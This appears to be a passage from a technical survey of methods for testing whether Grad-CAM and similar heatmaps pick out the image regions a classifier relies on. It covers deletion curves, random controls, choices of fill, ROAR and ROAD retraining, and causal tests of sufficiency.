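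A large drop in the logit can barely change the probability. If the nutcracker's logit were −1 instead of 4, blurring the highlighted region would still lower the blue jay logit by 3.8 points, but the probability would only fall from 99.995% to 99.8%. Anyone who looked only at probabilities would conclude that the region hardly mattered. But if the two classes were tied, a drop of just one point would lower the probability from 50% to 27%. The average drop in probability therefore depends heavily on how confident the network was before blurring.

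The logit drop does not account for the other classes, so the margin is recorded too. Sharma defines the runner-up as the other class with the highest logit in each version of the photo, so the margins before and after the intervention may be measured against different classes.

### Occlusion maps and average drop

Selvaraju and colleagues compared Grad-CAM with occlusion maps, which record the effect of covering each patch of a photo, and found only a weak correlation for classifiers. For a network that answers questions about photos, the correlation was much higher, at 0.60, compared with 0.42 for Guided Backpropagation, an older gradient method. Part of Grad-CAM's appeal was that, by their account, it takes orders of magnitude less computation than an occlusion map.

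A rank correlation takes every patch into account, including the many background patches whose order is probably mostly noise, so it isn't quite the right measure for region suppression. The correlation can be low even if covering the brightest patch has the largest effect.

In 2018 Chattopadhay and colleagues introduced Grad-CAM++, a variant that weights the gradients differently, and with it a score called average drop. The experimenter multiplies the photo by the heatmap, so that bright areas stay and dark areas fade out, and measures how much of the class's probability is lost:

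$$\text{Average drop} = \frac{100}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\frac{\max(0,\; p_i - o_i)}{p_i}$$

Here $p_i$ is the probability on photo $i$ and $o_i$ is the probability on the masked copy. Average drop keeps the highlighted region and removes the rest, so it's closer to a test of sufficiency. The name is confusing because a large drop is a bad result here, unlike in region suppression, where it is a good one. Cai's scores for ResNet-18 are of this type.

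Average drop also has the area problem in reverse, because it favors broad maps regardless of whether they highlight the right region. A map that was bright everywhere would leave the photo intact and get a perfect score of zero.

### Deletion and insertion curves

Any single fraction of the photo is an arbitrary choice, so deletion and insertion curves test a range of fractions. For the deletion curve, the experimenter ranks all the pixels by their heatmap values and replaces them a few per cent at a time, starting with the highest, recording the class's probability after each step until none of the original pixels remain. The insertion curve starts from a blank or heavily blurred picture and restores the original pixels in the same order.

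The score for each curve is the area under it, which is just the average probability over the steps. Zhang and McMillan (2025), in *Beyond Output Faithfulness*, define the two areas as

$$V_{\text{Del}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\phi(x \otimes u_q), \qquad V_{\text{Ins}} = \frac{1}{|Q|}\sum_{q \in Q}\phi(x \otimes l_q),$$

where $\phi$ is the class's probability, $Q$ is the set of fractions, $u_q$ and $l_q$ are the top and bottom fraction $q$ of the pixels, and $x \otimes S$ is the photo with the pixels in $S$ replaced. A good map should have a low deletion area and a high insertion area. For a sense of scale, the deletion area would be 0.1 if the probability stayed at 1 for the first tenth of the pixels and then fell straight to 0.

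The areas also depend on where each curve starts. If one network gives an intact photo a probability of 0.6 and another gives it 0.99, the first will tend to have the smaller deletion area even if its map is no better. *Per-Lesion Mask-Supervised Attention for Multi-Label Diabetic Retinopathy Lesion Detection*, a study of retinal photos, corrects for this. For deletion, it also reports the original probability minus the area, and for insertion, the area minus the probability on the blurred starting picture.

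Zhang and McMillan computed both areas for many kinds of heatmap on 3,000 ImageNet photos per network, replacing the removed pixels with zeros. One method was Integrated Gradients, which gives every pixel its own value by adding up gradients as the picture gradually changes from blank to complete.

| Method | Deletion, VGG16 | Deletion, ResNet50 | Insertion, VGG16 | Insertion, ResNet50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
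| Grad-CAM | 0.102 | 0.139 | 0.453 | 0.563 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.039 | 0.065 | 0.098 | 0.154 |

Integrated Gradients has less than half of Grad-CAM's area under the deletion curve, where lower is better, and roughly a quarter of its area under the insertion curve, where higher is better. It would be very strange for the same method to do better on deletion and worse on insertion if both scores measured how well a map finds the pixels that matter.

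The most likely explanation is that the top pixels are arranged differently in the two maps. In an Integrated Gradients map they are scattered, so deleting them leaves small holes in every part of the bird, and the prediction collapses early. Restoring them produces coloured dots on a blank background, which the network doesn't classify as a bird. Grad-CAM's map is a smooth blob. Deleting it may remove the whole head but leave the wings and tail untouched, while restoring it brings back a complete head.

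Other results from the same experiment fit this explanation. Saliency and SmoothGrad, which also score individual pixels, did better than Grad-CAM on deletion and worse on insertion for both networks. Grad-CAM++, Score-CAM and Lift-CAM all produce smooth maps, and their scores were within 0.04 of Grad-CAM's in every comparison. The dots do put the network in an unusual state. When Zhang and McMillan compared VGG16's internal activations on partly restored photos with those on the intact ones, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match in direction, was only 0.26 for Integrated Gradients, compared with 0.64 for Grad-CAM++.

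Each area therefore partly measures how a network responds to a certain pattern of damage, and a paper that reports only one can make either kind of map look better, depending on which area it reports. Zhang and McMillan's main comparison ranks the methods against each other but includes no random ordering, so a deletion area of 0.102 doesn't by itself show that Grad-CAM beats chance. Neither curve shows pathway rerouting, where an altered photo gets its score through different internal features from the original.

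### Studies with a random control

A random control can considerably change the interpretation of a drop. *Explainable Face Recognition via Improved Localization* (2025) used SDD CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM, to find the parts of a face that a recognition network relied on. Removing the top 20% of the map lowered the network's confidence by 62.33% on average, while removing random areas of the same dimensions lowered it by 42.50%. The highlighted areas mattered more, but removing random areas still caused a drop about two thirds as large.

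*Alternative Strategies to Generate Class Activation Maps Supporting AI-based Advice*, a study of spinal fractures in X-rays, reports a positive result for Grad-CAM. Its control was RandomCAM, which weights the channels at random instead of by their gradients. Grad-CAM and HiResCAM were among the methods that did best against this control on ROAD, a removal score that fills in the removed region so that the mask is harder to detect. Two other scores, the drop and the increase in confidence, hardly distinguished the methods. The classifier was right on only 77% of its test images, so the result is about what influences a fairly weak network.

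Karimov, Zaim Gökbay and Baş (2026), in *Confounder-Matched Deep Learning on Cardiac CT*, ran a more careful control and found no consistent advantage for Grad-CAM. They trained four ResNet-18 networks to recognise tetralogy of Fallot, a congenital heart defect, in scans of 84 children, half of whom had it. Each network received a different box cropped from the heart. They ran a deletion test and an insertion test for each box, making eight comparisons.

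The Grad-CAM maps in this study had only 4 × 4 cells, so Karimov and colleagues made their random maps by enlarging 4 × 4 grids of noise in the same way, with ten draws, to make the controls as smooth and blobby as the real maps. They also resampled patients rather than individual slices for confidence intervals, which is the right choice because slices of the same heart aren't independent.

Grad-CAM was significantly better than the random maps in two comparisons, significantly worse in two, and indistinguishable from them in four. For one of the boxes, Grad-CAM did better on deletion but the random maps did better on insertion. Grad-CAM also did better than a second control, a blob in the centre of the image, in all eight comparisons, seven of them significantly. If Karimov and colleagues had used only the blob, they could have reported a clear success.

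The location of the anatomy may still matter to such networks. Karimov and colleagues trained another network on the whole heart and covered small cubes of tissue one at a time. At three of the four sites that physicians had marked, this lowered the predicted probability of disease 1.8 to 4.1 times as much as covering tissue at the same distance from the centre. The researchers suggest that the Grad-CAM maps were too coarse to find these sites, since each cell covered a quarter of the image in each direction. ResNet-18 has the kind of head for which the map exactly equals the effect of zeroing each cell, but the Grad-CAM experiment shows that this equality guarantees little when the experimenter changes pixels instead.

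Grad-CAM did worse than chance in one deletion test. In *AgroVisNet*, Mandal, Ahmed and Syfullah (2026) trained a small network to recognise diseases in photos of radish, potato and pointed gourd plants. Over 200 test photos, deleting pixels in Grad-CAM's order gave an area under the curve of 0.356, while deleting them in random order gave 0.225, which means the prediction score fell faster with random deletion. On insertion, Grad-CAM did slightly better than random, with 0.932 against 0.902.

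Mandal and colleagues point out that the leaf fills most of the frame and the signs of disease are spread across it, so removing a compact region can leave most of the useful texture. That is plausible, but the control also had the wrong shape. It removed random single pixels, which scatters the damage over the whole leaf, as Integrated Gradients does. A fairer control would have removed random blobs, especially since this network was unusually sensitive to speckled damage. Its accuracy stayed above 90% through the fourth of five levels of blur but fell to 67% at the third level of added noise.

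The experimenters also treat insertion as the more informative score for these photos. The advantage on insertion is only 0.03, and the random order already reached 0.902. The network tolerates blur so well that the blurred starting picture may have contained much of the evidence before they restored any pixels.

Other medical studies compare results on the masked image only with those on the intact image. *AdvBlur* (2025), on diabetic eye disease, masked the regions that Grad-CAM highlighted, and average accuracy over three datasets fell from 68.46% to 58.79%. The paper cites this as evidence that its network relies on clinically relevant features. But the fall ranged from 4 points on one dataset to 17 on another, and masking other parts of the retina might have reduced accuracy by a similar amount. *Enhancing brain tumor detection through deep learning and explainable AI techniques* covered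 the top 10% of Grad-CAM pixels in a scan with a tumour, and the model's confidence fell by 0.651. The paper concludes that the region was "causally important". A drop that large makes this likely for that scan, but testing a few random patches of the same size would have made the evidence much stronger.

Results from one network may not carry over to another. *A Comparative Analysis of Explainable AI (XAI) Techniques* tested two classifiers on images with the top 10% of pixels set to zero. With Grad-CAM's ranking, accuracy was 34.7% on VGG16 and 75.7% on a custom network. With LIME, which estimates the importance of image segments by hiding them in random combinations, accuracy was 72.5% on VGG16 and 43.9% on the custom network. The order of the two methods reversed between networks, so neither Grad-CAM result measures how good the method is in general.

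### Maps for two classes in the same photo

A map meant to explain "blue jay" should differ from the map for another class. Williamson, Dwyer and Ji (2025), in *CASE*, tested this on four networks trained on ImageNet. They sampled 1,000 photos for each network, kept those it classified correctly, and computed maps for the two classes it scored highest. They then measured the overlap between the brightest 5% of pixels in each map. A method passed if the median overlap was significantly below 50%. This is a lenient standard, since two random sets of that size would overlap by about 5%.

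Grad-CAM failed on ConvNeXt, ResNet and VGG. The p-values for ResNet and VGG were 1.0, which in a one-sided test like this means that the overlap was clearly above 50%, not just that the evidence was inconclusive. Grad-CAM passed on DenseNet at the last convolutional layer, but failed when Williamson and colleagues moved to the normalisation layer just before the pooling.

They suggest that DenseNet passed because its last convolutional layer is sparse and selective, with fewer than 20 active channels per class. The maps may instead look more specific because they cover so little of what the network computes. In DenseNet-201, that layer produces only 32 of the 1,920 channels that reach the classifier, so a map of it leaves out most of the evidence for either class.

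Williamson and colleagues regard high overlap as a failure of the heatmap method, which seems too harsh for ResNet. Because ResNet has a pooled linear head, a Grad-CAM map of its last feature map gives each cell's exact contribution to the logit. If the maps for two classes overlap, the same cells are raising both logits. This happens because each map shows what supports one class rather than what separates it from another. The coarse grid adds to the overlap, since 5% of a photo is only about two and a half cells of a 7 × 7 map.

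Region suppression has the same limitation if the experimenter records only one class's confidence. CASE is also the name of Williamson and colleagues' own heatmap method, which removes the part of a class's gradient shared with the classes the network most often confuses it with. CASE maps passed the overlap test on all four networks. But when Williamson and colleagues removed the top-ranked pixels, the predicted class's confidence fell by about the same amount on average for both methods, 0.11 to 0.19 for Grad-CAM and 0.12 to 0.21 for CASE, with no significant difference on any network. Measuring one class's confidence could not distinguish class-specific maps from maps that were nearly the same for both classes.

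The remedy is to track the other classes as well. *Finer-CAM* (2025) proposes a score called the relative confidence drop,

$$RD = (p^c - p_*^c) - (p^d - p_*^d),$$

where $c$ is the target class, $d$ is the most similar class, and the asterisk marks probabilities after masking. Covering a feature that only the blue jay has should give a high score, while covering one that it shares with the nutcracker should lower the evidence for both.

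Each probability depends on every logit, so it is cleaner to use logits in the same formula, which then gives the fall in the jay's lead over the nutcracker. In the worked example, the nutcracker's logit stayed at 4.0, so the 3.8-point drop in the jay's logit reduced its lead by the same amount. If the nutcracker's logit had also fallen by 3.8, the lead would still have been 5.0, and blurring the region would not have affected the choice between the two birds.

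## Experiments on how the removed pixels are replaced

A convolutional network needs a value for every pixel, so an experimenter who removes a region has to fill it with other values. The score then depends on the fill as well as on the loss of the original content.

In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, Agarwal and Nguyen describe a photo that a ResNet-50 classified as "freight car" with a probability of 0.832. The probability fell to 0.391 when they put a gray square over part of the car, and to 0.003 when they left the car in place but grayed out irregular pieces of the background. When they filled those same pieces with generated scenery instead, the probability was 0.898. The gray shapes themselves had therefore probably caused the drop to 0.003, so that drop is not good evidence that the background matters far more than the car.

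### Why a random control removes only part of the problem

Imagine an ideal edited photo, $x^*$, in which the region's evidence is gone and everything still looks natural. The logit drop then splits into two parts:

$$\Delta = \underbrace{y^c(x)-y^c(x^*)}_{E} \;+\; \underbrace{y^c(x^*)-y^c(x')}_{F}$$

$E$ is the effect of losing the evidence, and $F$ is the effect of using a real fill instead of the ideal edit. $F$ is positive if the fill confuses the network and negative if it leaves some of the evidence in place. Subtracting the drop for a matched random control gives

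$$\Delta_R-\Delta_C = (E_R-E_C)+(F_R-F_C).$$

The control cancels the fill's effect only if that effect is equally large in both regions, and often it isn't. Blurring a patch of clear sky produces more clear sky, so $F_C$ is close to zero, while blurring a bird produces an unnatural smear. In the worked example, blurring lowered the blue jay logit by 3.8 points in the highlighted region and 1.1 in the control. If lost evidence accounted for 2.4 and 0.5 of those points, the fill effects would be 1.4 and 0.6, and 0.8 of the 2.7-point excess would come from the blur. The bias can also go the other way, since a black rectangle stands out more against a bright sky in the control region than over a crow in the highlighted one.

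Nobody can measure $E$ and $F$ separately, because there is no single ideal photo. A branch, some leaves or another bird could have been behind the wing. But covering places that shouldn't matter much gives a rough idea of $F$. Agarwal and Nguyen slid a 53-pixel square across 1,000 photos. At positions outside the object's bounding box, the probability changed by 0.09 on average when they filled the square with gray and by 0.04 when they inpainted it.

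A large fill effect can also hide a region's importance. In *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging*, Jain, Salman and colleagues (2022) blacked out 16-pixel patches of ImageNet photos, and a ResNet-50 began predicting "maze", "crossword puzzle" and "carton". Its predictions flipped quickly even when the researchers removed the least relevant patches first. They then compared four LIME heatmaps for each photo, one of them random, and found that removing the top-ranked patches flipped the predictions at about the same rate for all four. The heatmaps may also have been poor, because LIME builds them from masked photos too. If masks ruin the prediction wherever they are placed, masking the highlighted region can't hurt it more than masking the control region, even if the network relied on the highlighted region.

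### What each simple fill leaves behind

Agarwal and Nguyen also compared fills directly. They took 1,000 photos of birds, outlined each bird with a segmentation network, replaced the whole bird, and ran the Inception-v3 classifier on the result. The last column gives MS-SSIM, a standard measure of visual similarity that equals 1 for identical pictures.

| Bird replaced with | Still classified correctly | Similarity to the original |
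|---|---|---|
| Nothing (original photo) | 92.3% | 1.000 |
| Blur | 26.4% | 0.941 |
| Gray | 13.3% | 0.731 |
| Inpainted background | 8.9% | 0.707 |
| Random noise | 4.4% | 0.692 |

Blurring removes the least information, because it takes out fine detail but keeps low frequencies, meaning broad areas of colour and the rough shape. When Agarwal and Nguyen blurred 2,000 entire photos with a radius of 10 pixels, the average confidence in the right class was still 0.32. Blurring a jay's wing leaves a blue smudge, so if the network relies on the colour, the logit drop will understate how much the wing matters. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) suggests blurring as a good way to erase information, which is hard to reconcile with these results unless the blur is very strong.

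Filling the mask with gray, or with the dataset's mean colour, removes everything inside it but leaves its outline. A bird-shaped gray patch, for example, still shows the silhouette of a bird. Grad-CAM masks usually don't trace the object this closely, so they should reveal less of its shape. They still leave a sharp edge, which can raise the measured effect by making the photo look strange.

Filling the region with black leaves the same outline as filling it with gray, often with more contrast. It also barely changes pixels that were already dark, so a blacked-out crow still looks a lot like a crow. In papers, "set pixels to zero" may refer to either colour, because many networks receive pixels with the dataset's mean subtracted, which makes zero gray.

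Noise gave the lowest accuracy of the four, but some of the drop may come from the fine texture that noise adds to the photo. Noise also did better than inpainting by Agarwal and Nguyen's own measure, which weakens their argument that inpainting removes the evidence most effectively. They write that blurred or grayed-out birds are three times as recognisable as inpainted ones, which is right for blur, but the ratio for gray is only 1.5. The better argument for inpainting is that it lowered accuracy almost as far as noise did while producing something that looks like a photo.

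With some networks, the experimenter can remove a region without filling it. A vision transformer cuts the photo into patches and processes them as a set, so the experimenter can leave some out. When Jain and colleagues did this, the transformer mostly kept its original predictions even with large parts of the photo missing, and its own LIME heatmaps clearly outperformed the random ones. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (2026), a case study on breast scans, recommends a similar method for transformers that blocks attention to the removed patches, but notes that medical imaging researchers rarely use it. A ResNet can't skip patches, so most Grad-CAM experiments still need a fill.

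### Inpainting and its substitutes

An inpainting model fills a hole with generated content that fits the surroundings. Agarwal and Nguyen used DeepFill-v1, which is now old. Its main weakness for this purpose, which newer generators share, is that it can put back what the experimenter wanted to remove.

The freight car shows this too. When the inpainter filled the square over part of the car, it completed the car, and the probability was 0.840, slightly higher than on the original. The gray square had lowered it to 0.391. We can't tell from either number whether the network used that part of the car, because the gray square added a strange object and the inpainter replaced the evidence with similar evidence. Likewise, an inpainter that can see a jay's head and tail may paint another blue wing. The drop in probability then measures only what the wing adds beyond what the rest of the photo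 already implies, which may be almost nothing even if the network relies heavily on blue wings.

A larger mask would also cover the head and tail, but it gives the generator more freedom. *A Meaningful Perturbation Metric for Evaluating Explainability Methods* (Cohen, Chefer and Wolf, 2025) masks at most half the photo because beyond that the generator often adds a new object. Filling in the background around a visible object is even harder. DeepFill-v1 added feathers and beaks to the background, so it is a poor choice for experiments that keep the object and remove everything else.

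Inpainting does not work for classifiers that detect AI-generated images, because the inpainting model leaves the traces that the classifier relies on. Kuturin and colleagues instead fill the removed region with pixels from a paired source image.

Cohen and colleagues deliberately paint in a substitute object. They prompt Stable Diffusion, an image generator, with the name of the runner-up class and have it repaint the area covered by the top 10% to 50% of the heatmap. The heatmap gets credit only if the prediction changes to that class. This excludes predictions such as "jigsaw puzzle", which earlier tests counted as successes. When pixels were deleted, real heatmaps were often hard to tell from random ones on all four networks tested. The same was true of filling with the mean colour on the three convolutional networks. The new test separated real heatmaps from random ones. It also changed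 the best-scoring method on the convolutional networks from SmoothGrad to Grad-CAM or FullGrad, another gradient method.

This doesn't quite test whether the network used the region, though. Painting a nutcracker over a jay's wing removes evidence for the jay but also adds evidence for the nutcracker, which could be enough to change the prediction. To check whether the repainted area caused the change, Cohen and colleagues compute a new heatmap with the method they are evaluating, which is partly circular. They also report that their rankings agree better with people's preferences, but people can't see what the network used.

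### Rankings that depend on the fill

*Back to the Baseline* (Picard, Boissin and colleagues, 2025) scored more than 15 heatmap methods on a ResNet50, using over 2,000 photos and a range of fills (which it calls "baselines"), including noise, constant colours and shuffled pixels. The methods' deletion ranking changed substantially with the fill, so a researcher could make a favoured method look better by choosing a fill that suits it.

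They prove that this happens even with a linear model. If the score is a weighted sum of pixel values, replacing pixel $i$ with a constant $c$ lowers the score by $w_i(x_i-c)$. If one pixel has weight 1 and value 10, and another has weight 3 and value 5, a black fill ($c=0$) gives drops of 10 and 15, so the second pixel matters more. A dark gray fill ($c=4$) gives drops of 6 and 3, which reverses the order. The order changes because each fill compares the pixels with a different value, not because the altered image is an unusual input, since a linear model applies the same weights to every input.

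*The Neglected Baseline in Model Interpretation* (Cui and Fan, 2026) makes this point about explanations in general. An explanation accounts for the difference between the output on the actual input and the output on some reference input, but many methods leave the reference unspecified. DETR, a network that locates objects, still produced boxes and class scores when Cui and Fan gave it a black image, so a black image can't be assumed to produce a zero output. Picard and colleagues similarly found that, for most of the fills they tried, a classifier confidently predicted some class even when the whole image was fill. The statement "removing the wing lowers the logit by 3.8" is therefore incomplete unless it specifies that the wing was replaced with a blurred version, because another fill would give a different number.

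Cui and Fan go further and reject removal tests. They give the analogy of a couple with a child. The child wouldn't exist if either parent were removed, so a removal test gives each parent all the credit. This is a good objection to using removal to divide up credit, but region suppression only has to show that the region makes a difference. Cui and Fan prefer to check whether the attributions account for the difference between the two outputs. That check can't replace an intervention, because a heatmap could pass it with attributions that add up to the right total but are in the wrong places.

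Picard and colleagues measured how much each fill weakened the logits and how far it moved the network's internal activations from those of ordinary images. Fills that removed more information generally produced stranger images, and inpainting had the same trade-off. They proposed generating a fill for each network that brings the activations just before the final layer to zero. This did better on the trade-off, but using a different fill for each network makes networks harder to compare.

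### Changing pixels by one brightness level

Nieradzik, Stephani and Keuper (2024), in *Reliable Evaluation of Attribution Maps in CNNs*, avoid the visible mask by altering pixels instead of removing them. They shift every colour value in the photo by one level out of 255, using the gradient to estimate whether up or down will hurt the prediction more. Then they undo the changes in the order given by the heatmap. If the prediction recovers early, the heatmap gets a high score.

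They tested 14 kinds of heatmap on 15 combinations of dataset and network, along with two controls: a random map, which should rank last, and an edge detector, which should rank second to last. With the tiny changes, both controls ranked as expected in all 15 cases. With ordinary deletion, the random map ranked last in only two. Its average deletion score was 0.302, slightly better than Grad-CAM's 0.310, but the comparison is unfair because the random map's pixels are scattered.

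Passing these checks makes the method more consistent, but the wing stays fully visible, so the test measures where the network is sensitive to tiny, specially chosen changes rather than how it responds to losing the wing. That is close to what a gradient already measures, so it isn't surprising that SmoothGrad and plain gradients usually ranked highest. It's also debatable whether the altered photos are ordinary inputs. Their brightness histograms barely change, but cameras wouldn't produce that pattern of changes.

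### Retraining on masked photos

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2018), Hooker, Erhan and colleagues took a different approach, making the masked photos familiar to the network. Their method, RemOve And Retrain (ROAR), works like this:

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test photo.
2. Replace the top 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of pixels in each photo with the mean colour.
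3. Train a new network from scratch on the masked training photos.
4. Measure its accuracy on the masked test photos, and average over five training runs.

Hooker and colleagues' results strongly support retraining the network after pixels are removed. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photos, the original ResNet-50 was right only 0.5% of the time, but a retrained one reached 63.53%, compared with 76.68% on intact photos. Most of the information needed for the label was still there, but the original network couldn't use it in that form. In ROAR, their remove-and-retrain test, a good heatmap should make accuracy fall further than a random one does. Plain gradients, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation did no better than random heatmaps. Hooker and colleagues didn't test Grad-CAM.

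But the retrained network isn't the one that produced the heatmaps. ROAR tests whether the remaining pixels still predict the label, while region suppression tests whether a particular network used the removed ones. If someone removed the watermark from every horse photo and retrained, the new network could learn to recognise horses by their bodies, and its accuracy might not fall. Under ROAR, the watermark would then appear unimportant, even though the original network depended on it. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge both the change of network and the problem of redundant evidence. They argue that a fall in accuracy makes it very likely that the removed pixels informed the original network. That is reasonable, but unchanged accuracy is little evidence of whether the original network used those pixels.

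During retraining, the new network can also learn from the masks. In *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods*, Rong, Leemann and colleagues (2022) trained a network on only the masks for CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten classes. It reached almost 80% accuracy, compared with 85% on the full photos. A heatmap that outlines the object perfectly could therefore do badly under ROAR, because the retrained network can infer the class from the outline.

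Their alternative, RemOve And Debias (ROAD), makes the mask harder to see. It sets each removed pixel to a weighted average of its eight neighbours:

$$x_{i,j} = \tfrac{1}{6}\,(\text{sum of the 4 direct neighbours}) + \tfrac{1}{12}\,(\text{sum of the 4 diagonal neighbours})$$

Neighbouring pixels may be missing too, so the computer solves all these equations together and then adds a little noise. With this fill, retraining hardly changed the ranking of heatmap methods. With the most relevant pixels removed first, the rank correlation between results with and without retraining was 0.84, compared with 0.15 for a constant fill. ROAD therefore skips retraining, which cuts computing time by about 99% and, more importantly, means the test is on the original network again.

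ROAD is a useful fill, but Rong and colleagues validated it with methods that score individual pixels. A Grad-CAM mask leaves one large hole, which ROAD fills smoothly by averaging inward from the edges, so the result may be closer to a strong blur than to a natural photo.

Neither method removes the effect of mask shape. In *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023), Song, Cha and Seo ran ROAR on photos of birds with two kinds of random mask. With half of each photo removed, the retrained network classified 71% of the photos correctly when the missing pixels were scattered and 28% when they formed one rectangle. Blurring a heatmap can't add information about the network, yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons and the ROAD score in 78. Grad-CAM's maps are already smooth, and blurring them had no consistent effect, but the bias towards smooth maps should still favour Grad-CAM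 over methods that score individual pixels. The random control therefore needs the same shape as the highlighted region even when the experimenter retrains the network.

### What newer retraining methods repair

*Rethinking Explanation Evaluation Under the Retraining Scheme* (Cai, Ardoin and colleagues, 2026) offers another explanation for ROAR's poor results. Some pixels get negative values on a heatmap because they favour a different class more strongly. If a feature adds 1 point to the blue jay logit and 3 to the nutcracker's, it lowers the probability of "blue jay" even though it is part of the jay. Removing the pixels with the highest values first leaves such pixels in the photo, and a new network can learn to recognise jays from them. Grad-CAM sets negative values to zero, so removing the pixels it ranks highest would often leave them in place too.

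One remedy is to rank pixels by the size of their values, ignoring the sign. Cai and colleagues prefer to keep the highest-ranked pixels, remove the rest and see how well the network can still learn the task. The version that needs the least computation updates only the final layer of the original network, using 10% of the training photos. It is about 100 times faster than full retraining, and the resulting network stays much closer to the one the heatmap was meant to explain.

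Cai and colleagues tested three methods on three small datasets, and all three scored worse than random under ROAR with 90% of pixels removed. In the versions that keep the top pixels, Integrated Gradients consistently came first. They count this as a success because theory favours that method, but agreement with an expected winner is weak evidence that a test is right. On ImageNet, Integrated Gradients worked well for a ResNet50 but was barely distinguishable from random for the SwinT transformer. They didn't test Grad-CAM.

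The new versions fix the problem with negative values and avoid most of the computation. They only partly fix the problem of changing the network, because a new final layer can use internal features that the old one ignored. Keeping the top pixels also tests whether they are enough to predict the label, not whether the original prediction needed them.

Retraining with masked images makes more sense before the heatmaps are computed than after. Jain and colleagues trained a ResNet with half the patches missing at random, which made its predictions much more stable under masking. If that is the network people will use, a suppression test on it is a test of the right model.

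### Repeating the test with several fills

No single fill is reliable on its own, so it is best to repeat the suppression test with several fills that have different faults and report whether the highlighted region still beats the controls under each one. Blur, mean colour and inpainting are a sensible set. *What Pixels Are Enough?* (2026), which introduces a new heatmap method, reports results with both the mean colour and ROAD's fill, and other papers could easily do the same.

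The masks, including the random ones, should stay the same for every fill. For the blue jay, with invented numbers, the report might look like this:

| Fill | Drop, highlighted region | Average drop, 19 random regions | Excess | Rank out of 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blur | 3.8 | 1.1 | 2.7 | 1 |
| Mean colour | 5.6 | 2.5 | 3.1 | 1 |
| Inpainting | 1.9 | 0.2 | 1.7 | 2 |

The drops differ in size, as expected, because each fill makes a different comparison. But the highlighted region ranks at or near the top with all three fills, so the conclusion that it matters more than most other regions doesn't depend on any one fill. Averaging the three drops would hide this consistency.

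Removing the Grad-CAM region may lower the score more than removing the comparison regions when the fill is gray, but not when it is inpainted. In that case, the experimenter should look at the inpainted photos. A new blue wing means the inpainter restored the evidence, and a larger mask may help. If the photos show only leaves where the wing was, the gray patch itself probably caused much of the earlier drop. If the region has the larger effect with every fill except blur, the blur may have left the colour behind. Listing the new predictions also helps. A change from "blue jay" to "Clark's nutcracker" is plausible, while a change to "crossword puzzle" suggests the network was classifying the mask.

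The experimenter should choose the fills before seeing the results and report all of them. An inpainter may happen to paint in another bird, so generating several versions of each photo is useful. If the choice of fill changes whether removing the highlighted region or the control region has the larger effect, the test hasn't shown that the network uses the highlighted region.

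## Tests of sufficiency and of the internal route to the prediction

Even with a perfect fill, covering one region at a time can miss evidence that a classifier uses. Suppose a photo shows two dogs, and a network's "dog" logit equals the evidence from the clearer one. The left dog provides 9 points and the right dog 8, so the logit is 9. Covering the left dog lowers the logit only to 8, and covering the right dog doesn't change it. These results might suggest that the network uses neither dog, but covering both together lowers the logit to 0.

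### Redundant parts and jointly needed parts

Other evidence counts only in combination. Suppose a network needs both a blue wing and a crest to recognise a blue jay, and its blue jay logit is the lower of the two parts' scores. If the wing scores 9 and the crest 8, the logit is 8, and covering either part lowers it to 0. In this table, the best rival class has a logit of 4 throughout.

| Version of the photo | "Dog" logit | Prediction | "Blue jay" logit | Prediction |
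|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 9 | Dog | 8 | Blue jay |
| Left dog / wing removed | 8 | Dog | 0 | Rival |
| Right dog / crest removed | 9 | Dog | 0 | Rival |
| Both removed | 0 | Rival | 0 | Rival |
| Only left dog / wing kept | 9 | Dog | 0 | Rival |
| Only right dog / crest kept | 8 | Dog | 0 | Rival |

Either dog is sufficient for the prediction, so neither is necessary. The prediction from the wing and the crest requires both parts, so neither is sufficient alone. Removing one dog gives the same result as keeping only the other because the background contributes nothing in this example. In a real photo the two tests can give different results, since keeping only one dog also removes the grass, the lead and the owner.

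Comparing the joint drop with the sum of the separate drops helps to tell the two cases apart. The separate drops for the dogs add up to 1, but removing both lowers the logit by 9, so the dogs can stand in for each other. For the jay, the separate drops add up to 16 and the joint drop is only 8, so the parts depend on each other. If the joint drop equals the sum, the parts contribute independently, as cells of the last feature map do in a network with a pooled linear head.

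Even in such a network, the predicted class can have redundant support. If each of two dogs adds 5 points and the rival class is at 4, covering either dog still leaves 5 points, so the prediction doesn't change. The flip rate would therefore miss both dogs, while the logit drop would correctly be 5 points for each.

Grad-CAM can highlight both dogs even when the gradient is nonzero at only one. Suppose the network has a single dog channel and takes its maximum over the grid. The gradient is then 1 at the left dog's cell and 0 everywhere else. Grad-CAM weights the whole channel by the average gradient, so the right dog, whose activation is 8/9 of the left dog's, appears 8/9 as bright. HiResCAM weights each cell by its own gradient and shows only the left dog. Averaging can highlight cells the network doesn't use, but it is useful here because the right dog is enough for the prediction.

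When a map has two bright areas, the experimenter should cover each one, cover both, and keep each one alone. Each keep-only test also needs a control that keeps a random region of the same size and shape. Two regions require few tests, but ten regions have 1,024 combinations.

### Causes under a contingency

The ordinary removal test checks whether the prediction would fail without the region. Philosophers have long known that this but-for test gives the wrong answer when a backup cause is available. Halpern and Pearl's theory of actual causality handles this by allowing the experimenter to remove the backup before applying the test.

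ReX, a tool that finds small sufficient regions in photos, draws on this theory. An early version appeared in *Explanations for Occluded Images* (2021). For a classifier $f$ that assigns class $c$ to a photo, a part $p$ is a cause of the prediction if there is some set $W$ of other parts such that

$$f(\text{photo without } W) = c \quad\text{and}\quad f(\text{photo without } W \text{ and } p) \neq c.$$

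The set $W$ is the contingency. If $W$ is empty, this reduces to the but-for test, as *Multiple Different Black Box Explanations for Image Classifiers* (2023) points out. The part's degree of responsibility is $1/(k+1)$, where $k$ is the size of the smallest contingency that works.

The right dog is the contingency for the left dog, because covering the right dog alone leaves the prediction unchanged, while covering both dogs changes it. The left dog is therefore a cause with a responsibility of 1/2, and so is the right dog. The jay's wing needs no contingency, so its responsibility is 1.

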